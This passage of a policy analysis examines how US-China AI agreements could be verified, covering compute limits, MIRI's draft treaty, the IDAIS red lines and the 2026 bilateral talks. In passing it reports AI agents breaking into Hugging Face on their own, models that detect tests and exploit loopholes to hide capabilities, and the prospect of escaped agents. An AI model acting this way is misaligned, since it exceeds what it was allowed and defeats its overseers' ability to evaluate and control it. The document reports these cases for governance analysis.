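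In small training experiments, this disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%. If the increase were the same for a frontier model, the 96-day run would take about 6 to 12 months, a serious delay in a race measured in months. However, the meter has only worked on simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set it off.

Combining methods would help. If three independent checks each had a 60% chance of exposing a secret run, the run would have a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of escaping all three. But checks are not independent if one corrupt official can tell the developer about all of them.

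### Test results and incident reports

To verify a test result, inspectors need to know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They can routinely compute a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Proving that the chips in someone else's data centre are running those weights is much harder, and the proposals for doing so depend on the unfinished devices described above. Baker and colleagues also warn that a verified score does not show that the test measures the right danger.

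China's preference for open-weight models makes part of the verification easy. Once a Chinese company publishes its weights, CAISI can download the model and run the agreed test without needing permission. CAISI would discover a broken promise only after release, but Beijing could not deny the result for long. Chinese officials would find it harder to check American promises because they cannot download the leading American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their services in China.

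Promises to report incidents are the hardest to verify, because outsiders can sometimes prove that a report is missing but can never prove that a government has reported everything. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, but Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them. Before the September summit, the United States proposed an emergency AI hotline with China, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. A hotline would speed up warnings but wouldn't reveal whether either government had withheld one.

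Inspectors would therefore depend on insiders to report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the simplest method and the closest to ready, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Dozens of engineers might know about an illegal training run, but only a handful might know about an escaped agent. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but no agreement protects a Chinese engineer who talks to American inspectors.

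In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer takes China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would withhold information about a major AI incident. Her forecast rests on a single precedent, but it is a good reason not to rely on reports alone.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The agreement to limit compute that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, shows how much verification a strict treaty would need. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, and it wants governments to prevent it until it can be made safe, potentially for decades. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on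 nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ operations. The ban would cover models that were already far from the frontier in 2026. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

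Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could secretly carry out a run that requires approval.

Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on compute ineffective. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance with the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

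The United States and China would form the first executive council, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and inspections. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, wording broad enough to include sabotage or an attack.

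Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty they propose, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. Their proposal takes its account of the danger from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the book makes a much fuller case for the existence of the danger than for a treaty as the solution. The proposal partly fills that gap by arguing that waiting would let chips spread and algorithms improve until inspectors could no longer keep up, which is consistent with the shrinking sites in the table.

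Other proposals are easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that set explicit limits, with bans starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 300,000 chips for 96 days and draw about 300 MW, which would be very hard to hide. But a limit that high could permit the models MIRI most fears.

### Spying, cheating and breakout

An inspector who can see everything a chip does could steal a model's weights or learn how a company trained it. The United States has more to lose because its developers are ahead. Data centres also hold customers' private data and may be used for military work. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both governments have examined and that reveal only whether the developer followed the rules. An outside power meter reveals much less than a record kept on the chip, which is a good reason to develop it first.

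MIRI's system would intrude well beyond data centres, since governments would track half a million dollars' worth of chips and question scientists about their work. An American ban on research would probably face a free speech challenge in court. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

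The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, published a harsher objection in July (NIPP, 2026). It argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because Beijing intends to cheat and knows that American law would make American companies comply. It says the Soviet Union did the same. Unequal compliance is a reasonable concern even if the institute is wrong about Beijing's motives. An American engineer can go to a journalist or a court, so verification methods that depend on people speaking up would expose more in the United States than in China. Sensors and inspections are less affected by this imbalance, provided both countries accept them on equal terms.

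Breakout is the danger that a country expels the inspectors and openly uses its chips for a banned run. With 100,000 chips at the earlier speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft leaves this risk, because it keeps existing chips so people can still use today's AI. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

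Verification would still warn each side if the other broke the agreement. American developers have far more chips than Chinese ones, so the United States could resume racing from a strong position if it noticed a violation quickly. It probably could not undo a month of secret progress, but openly breaking the agreement would gain China little unless that month was decisive.

### What nuclear inspectors counted

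New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged data, monitored each other by satellite, and could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The treaty didn't limit warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead even though a bomber could carry several.

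AI chips are harder to count than missile silos, submarines and bombers, which numbered only in the hundreds and had little civilian use. The computing power needed to train a dangerous AI model also falls by two thirds every year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. A data centre can switch from lawful to unlawful work with a change of software, and a trained model fits on a few portable drives.

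Promises about AI are in some ways easier to verify than promises about nuclear weapons were. A frontier training run uses megawatts for months, so it is harder to hide than a stored warhead, which is small and needs no power station. Inspectors could in principle use a trusted computer to rerun part of a calculation and confirm what happened, whereas they cannot safely repeat a nuclear explosion. AI chips also come from a few factories, and the chips' owners need to keep them running.

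American and Soviet negotiators chose limits they could check. Their first agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see. Moscow first accepted inspectors at its missile sites in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Sacks is right that counting missiles was easier than policing AI training, but this history is a reason to start AI agreements with what inspectors can already see.

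The New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, despite good verification. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear buildup among the causes.

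### Which promises Sacks is right about

| Chinese promise | What Washington could check alone | What Chinese consent would add today |
|---|---|---|
| No secret large data centres | Most sites above 10 MW, unless China hid them well | A count of the chips at known sites |
| No training run above 10²⁶ operations | Which known sites could do it | Inspections and records, but no proven way to identify training |
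| No release before an agreed test | Open-weight models, after release | Tests before release, with some doubt about which model the company uses |
| Reports of serious incidents | Incidents that outsiders discover | Interviews, with no guarantee of a full account |
| No research towards superintelligence | Very little | Interviews, which skilled liars could defeat |

Sacks's claim holds today for a ban on research, for training limits as low as MIRI's and for a complete record of incidents. It also holds for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, though the case is weaker. Inspectors could find most of the sites big enough for such a run, but the tools for telling what the chips are doing are still prototypes or simulations. If the two governments paid for trials in working data centres, the claim could become false for this limit within a few years, unless better algorithms first reduce the computing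 that such runs need.

He is wrong about tests of published models, which the United States can check for itself, and about most large data centres, whose existence it can also verify. He also treats every unverified promise as equally dangerous. The United States could lose its lead if it slowed its developers and China secretly did not, but it would lose very little by keeping a promise to report an escaped agent, even if China later hid one.

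## Joint scientific dialogue on existential risk

Scientists from different countries can discuss the dangers of AI without anyone having to verify a promise, because their discussions do not bind their governments. This scientific dialogue can take place in private meetings, joint statements or reports they write together. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "track two" and talks between officials "track one".

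In a negotiation, officials trade commitments. In joint research, people from both countries run experiments or build tools together. Technology transfer gives another country knowledge or equipment that helps it build something. These activities can overlap. For example, a researcher who explains how to make a model follow instructions more reliably is discussing safety, but may also help the listener build a better product.

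*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into "coordination", which means acknowledging shared views or pursuing the same goals separately, and "collaboration", which means working on those goals jointly. Most cooperation between American and Chinese scientists on extreme AI risks has been coordination.

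Dialogue can produce shared findings, such as agreement that models behave differently when they detect a test. It can also produce shared tests and red lines, which are specific behaviours or capabilities the parties agree must not be allowed. Dialogue creates personal contacts too. An American official trying to understand an accident in a Shanghai laboratory would benefit from knowing someone who can call a scientist there.

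### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is the longest-running series on extreme risks. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

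| Meeting | Date | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |
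| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The Beijing meeting produced the most specific text on loss of control. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help
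- take actions to increase its power unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

Hinton, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were among the signatories, along with the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance.

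Some of these lines forbid a capability, while the line on power forbids an action. The difference matters to a regulator. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own, the known damage was limited. Those models probably crossed the line on cyberattacks if it forbids the capability, but probably not if it forbids only the harm. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are also open to interpretation, so somebody still has to write tests based on the list.

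The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs, make developers prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, and give countries access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules adequate. The Trump administration rejects that kind of international authority. A government could enforce the red lines through its own law, but that would be only part of the scientists' plan.

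In London the emphasis shifted from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. In their statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger tests and, where necessary, delay a release. They wanted a legal compact to set these thresholds because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They also called for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They treated loss of control mainly as a danger to prepare for next.

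The narrower subject makes agreement easier, since neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have these tools. But it makes no progress on the harder dispute over superintelligence, which the earlier meetings left unresolved.

### Shared evidence and research priorities

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared assessment of frontier AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

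More than 30 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The Commerce Department had backed the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts of the new one and declined to back the final version. The administration did not explain why. The report lost little expertise as a result, because American scientists still helped to write it and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft reviewed it. But Washington's refusal makes the report harder to use as common ground in talks with Beijing.

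According to the report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A government that relied on a simple pass mark could be wrong about which models had crossed a red line.

Annual reports also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months, as the UN scientific panel estimated, it will be three to eight times as long by the next edition.

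Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025, and again on 18 and 19 May 2026, to discuss what to study next. The second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Government institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea took part, but the list of contributors includes no American government office. All contributors gave their own views, not their employers'.

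The 2026 edition covers four areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. The organisers added the last one because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The priorities for loss of control include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways for people to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The contributors also want developers of open-weight models to test what happens when someone deliberately retrains a model to do harm.

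Casper and Mindermann write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". Elsewhere they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large, because companies guard many of the methods that make their models both useful and controllable.

### The call to ban superintelligence

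In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, published a statement that began, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. In the Pekingnology transcript, Zeng counts himself and Xue among the supporters.

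The statement is easier to understand than a list of red lines, but harder to apply. It would ban a kind of system that does not exist yet, so someone would have to decide which present research leads to it. The signatories also did not say who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus. The range of signatories shows that concern about superintelligence crosses party and national lines, but it is weaker evidence that they would support inspections or limits on training.

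In a statement on 11 May 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders asked for both red lines and a treaty against superintelligence. According to his office, he wanted Trump and Xi to let top scientists draw up the red lines and share technical information.

Scientists had already drawn up red lines in Beijing without needing the presidents' permission. Trump and Xi could send government scientists, make sure nobody was punished for attending, and promise an official response to the recommendations. Sanders did not say who would choose the scientists or what technical information they would share. Sharing information is the riskier part of his proposal because, while some of it would help both countries control AI, some would mainly help the country that is behind.

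### Which subjects rivals can discuss

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart. They ask whether working together could:

- advance the most capable AI in general
- help a rival catch up
- expose secrets about other sensitive technology or infrastructure
- give a participant a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in a shared tool

They apply these criteria to four areas of research.

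| Area | Main dangers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Secrets about chips and data centres, hidden flaws in the tools | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | Countries steering the rules to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure | Use of shared computing for other purposes, tampering | More challenging |
| Evaluation of models | Methods that bring out a model's strongest abilities, sensitive test material | More challenging |

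Bucknall and colleagues judge the areas relative to one another, and each area includes safer and riskier projects. They do not tell governments to avoid the harder areas, and they did not measure the benefits of working on any of them.

A common definition of an AI incident is a fairly safe subject for American and Chinese scientists to discuss. They could consider whether a report is due when an agent leaves its test environment, or only when it damages somebody else's system. The work would not make any model more capable. Neither side would have to describe its own models, because both could use public cases such as the Hugging Face attack. They would not need access to each other's computers, so there would be little opportunity for sabotage. The main danger is that one country would push for a definition that covered the other's accidents and left out its own. The definition would be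 useful soon, because the two governments agreed in September to warn each other of serious incidents.

A joint test of whether a model could shut down an electricity grid is much riskier. A realistic test needs details of how the grid works and where it is weak, which neither government would give the other. Testers would also look for the prompts and tools that get the best performance out of the model, and visiting testers could use those methods at home. Bucknall and colleagues point out that asking models to "think step by step" served as a testing technique and also made models better at many tasks. The visiting testers might also need privileged access to the model or the test system, which they could misuse.

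The two countries could still run such tests separately and compare how they decide that a result is dangerous. The scientists would do better to discuss this method than the scores, because even disclosing that an American model had failed would reveal something about American capabilities to China.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is more optimistic about joint testing. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an article for the state-run China Daily, Castro (2025) proposes that researchers from both countries attack advanced models together to find weaknesses, with strict protection for intellectual property. He would leave regulation to each country. He writes that none of this work requires trust, only competence and coordination. Comparing published incidents would require almost no trust, but joint attacks on an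 unreleased model would require a good deal.

As a historical example, he cites cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear security during the Cold War, but the main programme of that kind began in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Bucknall and colleagues give better examples of cooperation between active rivals. In one, from the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

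### The experts in Geneva in 1958

The best test of scientific dialogue between rivals is probably the 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva. President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to know whether an international system could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries worked on the question from 1 July to 21 August. The governments had chosen the delegates and the question, so the conference was much closer to official talks than IDAIS is, but the experts had no power to agree to a ban.

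The experts concluded that a control system was feasible, with about 170 stations on land, 10 ships, and inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It would have a good chance of detecting explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about 1 kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they resemble earthquakes. The experts thought the network could tell most earthquakes from explosions down to about 5 kilotons, leaving perhaps 20 to 100 unexplained events a year.

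Eisenhower responded to the report the next day by offering to suspend American nuclear tests for a year and negotiate a ban. Talks began on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

But the estimate for underground explosions relied largely on a single American test in 1957. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and their seismic signals were weaker than expected. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that the planned network would perform as promised only for explosions of at least about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. American physicists then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

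Soviet officials suspected that the United States was looking for an excuse to keep testing. When scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the new data meant, and Eisenhower complained about "politically guided" Soviet experts. The negotiators also never agreed on how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. In 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

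The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. Each country monitored the others with its own instruments, so nobody built the network designed in Geneva. The experts still helped make the treaty possible by starting the negotiations and showing which tests were easy to detect. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more to make the leaders want an agreement.

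The conference had influence because two governments had asked for an answer and were waiting for it. IDAIS chooses its own questions, and no government has to reply. Washington and Beijing could ask a similar question about AI, such as how reliably instruments at a known data centre could identify a training run above 10²⁶ operations. This question falls under verification research, one of the two areas Bucknall and colleagues consider less challenging.

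The scientists would have to publish how uncertain they were and revise their answer often. In 1959, a single set of new measurements damaged trust. With AI, the first answer will probably go out of date as algorithms improve. Governments would also have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept, because no measurement can settle that.

### Whether the Chinese participants are independent

Critics of Sanders's meeting pointed to his guests' government roles, and the same objection applies to IDAIS. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists among the Shanghai signatories two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed. A Chinese scientist would take a much greater risk than an American by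 publicly attacking their own government's AI policy.

The texts nonetheless include positions that would be inconvenient for China. In London the scientists wrote that tests and delays were particularly important for open-weight models, on which China's leading developers depend far more than American ones do. Zeng and Xue also supported a ban on superintelligence, which Beijing has not proposed. They are doing more than repeating official policy, though this does not prove that they would oppose their government on a subject it cared about more.

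American and other Western participants have interests too. A researcher from Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and so did people whose organisations campaign for stricter AI rules. Publishing the evidence for a technical claim is the better safeguard, because others can then check it. A scientist with government ties may be better informed about what the Chinese government intends but less free to be frank, and the US government should not treat the scientist's account as a commitment.

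### Leaks and legitimacy

A careful agenda reduces the danger of leaks but does not remove it, because participants also talk outside the sessions. The added risk is probably small if the subjects are well chosen. American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A few days of discussion about published work would add little to that exchange.

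Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think AI safety talks also give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The benefit could be considerable, because Chinese companies publish their models but disclose less about their safety tests. But Chinese participants will also be trying to learn about American laboratories, which have more secrets to protect.

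The objection about legitimacy is that a joint statement helps Beijing present itself as a responsible power while it censors chatbots and supports hacking. A government can use a photograph of famous scientists in this way. How much a statement helps Beijing depends on what the visitors sign. Praise for China's general approach would give Beijing credit, whereas a statement asking every country to test its models does not imply that China has done so. American scientists can also refuse to sign.

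The scientists may also agree with each other more than their governments do. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers worry less about existential risk than Americans assume. They are more concerned about deepfakes of political leaders, users' dependence on chatbots and threats to the Communist Party's rule. Chan thinks Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but believe the point at which it might get out of control is still far off. An American who had met only the signatories of the IDAIS statements could easily overestimate how much Beijing would give up to prevent that loss of control.

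Chan does see shared fears about cyberattacks and runaway systems. American experts who went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control also returned believing there was common ground, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. But such contacts are easily strained. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose institute took part in unofficial talks before the September summit, said Amodei's essay had left Chinese safety experts worried and disappointed. She thought it made the room for cooperation look smaller than they had expected, as Olcott, Leahy and colleagues (2026) reported in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*.

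### Evidence of influence

The declarations have not visibly changed what developers build. Companies whose staff signed or contributed to them still compete to release stronger models, and no leading developer has stopped working towards superintelligence because of the 2025 statement. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. A lack of research therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle.

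There are more signs of influence on governments, especially China's, but most are indirect. After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, a research group whose chief executive took part, but they may just have been polite. Hinton also met privately with Chinese officials in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

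A year later Xi spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, from Stanford University, calls this his first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI, but its contributors doubt that he meant the phrase as safety researchers do. The day before, an essay in the party's leading theory journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. China's voluntary safety framework covers self-improvement and deception, as the Beijing red lines do. The scientists may have helped put these subjects on the agenda, but no public document shows that they did. Chinese officials had other reasons to worry, including security problems with AI agents in China.

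In the United States, the clearest effect has been on Sanders. He opened his May statement with the warnings he had heard from the scientists at the Capitol, and in September he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. The administration has moved away from the scientists' joint work, as its refusal to back the 2026 safety report shows. Bessent said in May that the two governments would try to keep the strongest models from terrorists, less than a month after the London meeting recommended something similar. But the hacking abilities of new American models had already alarmed his department, so he probably did not need the scientists to suggest it.

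Expert dialogue more plausibly influenced the November 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been holding unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and these may have contributed. But the talks had run for about five years by then, and the presidents' commitment covered only one use of AI.

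## Talks between the American and Chinese governments

Unlike scientists, officials can commit their governments, but American and Chinese officials have so far committed theirs to very little on AI. The two governments have agreed to exchange views on its risks and benefits and to warn each other of serious incidents. Their presidents have affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and, according to the American account, other major military decisions. Neither government has accepted a limit on its companies or given the other any say in its laws.

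The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 was cooperation of this kind. It let their leaders exchange messages quickly in a crisis without changing either country's arsenal.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive", according to Xu and Yang (2024), in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by agencies including the science ministry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from the make-up of the delegations that Washington wanted a specialised channel for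 managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had.

That August, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese summary of the meeting indicated that a second round would follow (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024)). It did not take place before President Biden left office. But Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). The United States had already made that promise about its own weapons in 2022, and China first joined it in Lima.

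The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the channel, instead of an agency that understood frontier models and had power over them. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the new administration was also turning against international discussion of AI risk.

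### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

Two years after the Geneva meeting, Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks on AI at their Beijing summit. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that it was less prepared.

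On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped to discuss common protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

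The White House confirmed both commitments in a fact sheet on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. The two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical, but the Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

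The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing kept its own term and that its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The American term is misleading because the dialogue covers ordinary AI and includes no commitment about the hypothetical superintelligence that Sanders's guests wanted to prevent.

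A more important difference is what the talks are for. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have the central role in it (Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, which is partly why a dialogue between two governments suits it. This difference may not matter while the two governments are comparing accidents, but it would if they agreed on a definition of a dangerous model and Beijing then proposed it at the UN.

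Bessent discussed the next round of talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

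### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, since most military decisions don't involve them.

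The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but China has not publicly committed to it.

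Bessent also gave two versions of the rule, one requiring people to take part in "any" military decision and the other barring AI from being autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target during an operation approved by a general would break the first version but could satisfy the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which version applies or how anyone would monitor it.

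The weaker version would change little in the United States. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he did not say what these were.

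### Whether the November exchange took place

On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session. As of 5 December there was no public report that it had taken place or that either side had cancelled it.

The White House could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen met its deadline, but the Chinese commitment was more specific. China's commerce ministry had said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue and that the next session would take place before the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Both governments had publicised the earlier session, so their silence about this one suggests a delay, although it may have happened quietly.

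Relations were getting worse at the time. On 30 November the US government warned American companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing told it to stop its "malicious smearing". The Associated Press expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, WPXI). Neither government has announced an AI agreement or a session of the dialogue for that meeting.

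The link to trade gives the AI talks regular access to powerful officials, which the Geneva channel lacked. It also makes the talks vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and chips. If the trade truce ends on 10 January without an extension, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be managing the trade dispute.

### What the incident channel still needs

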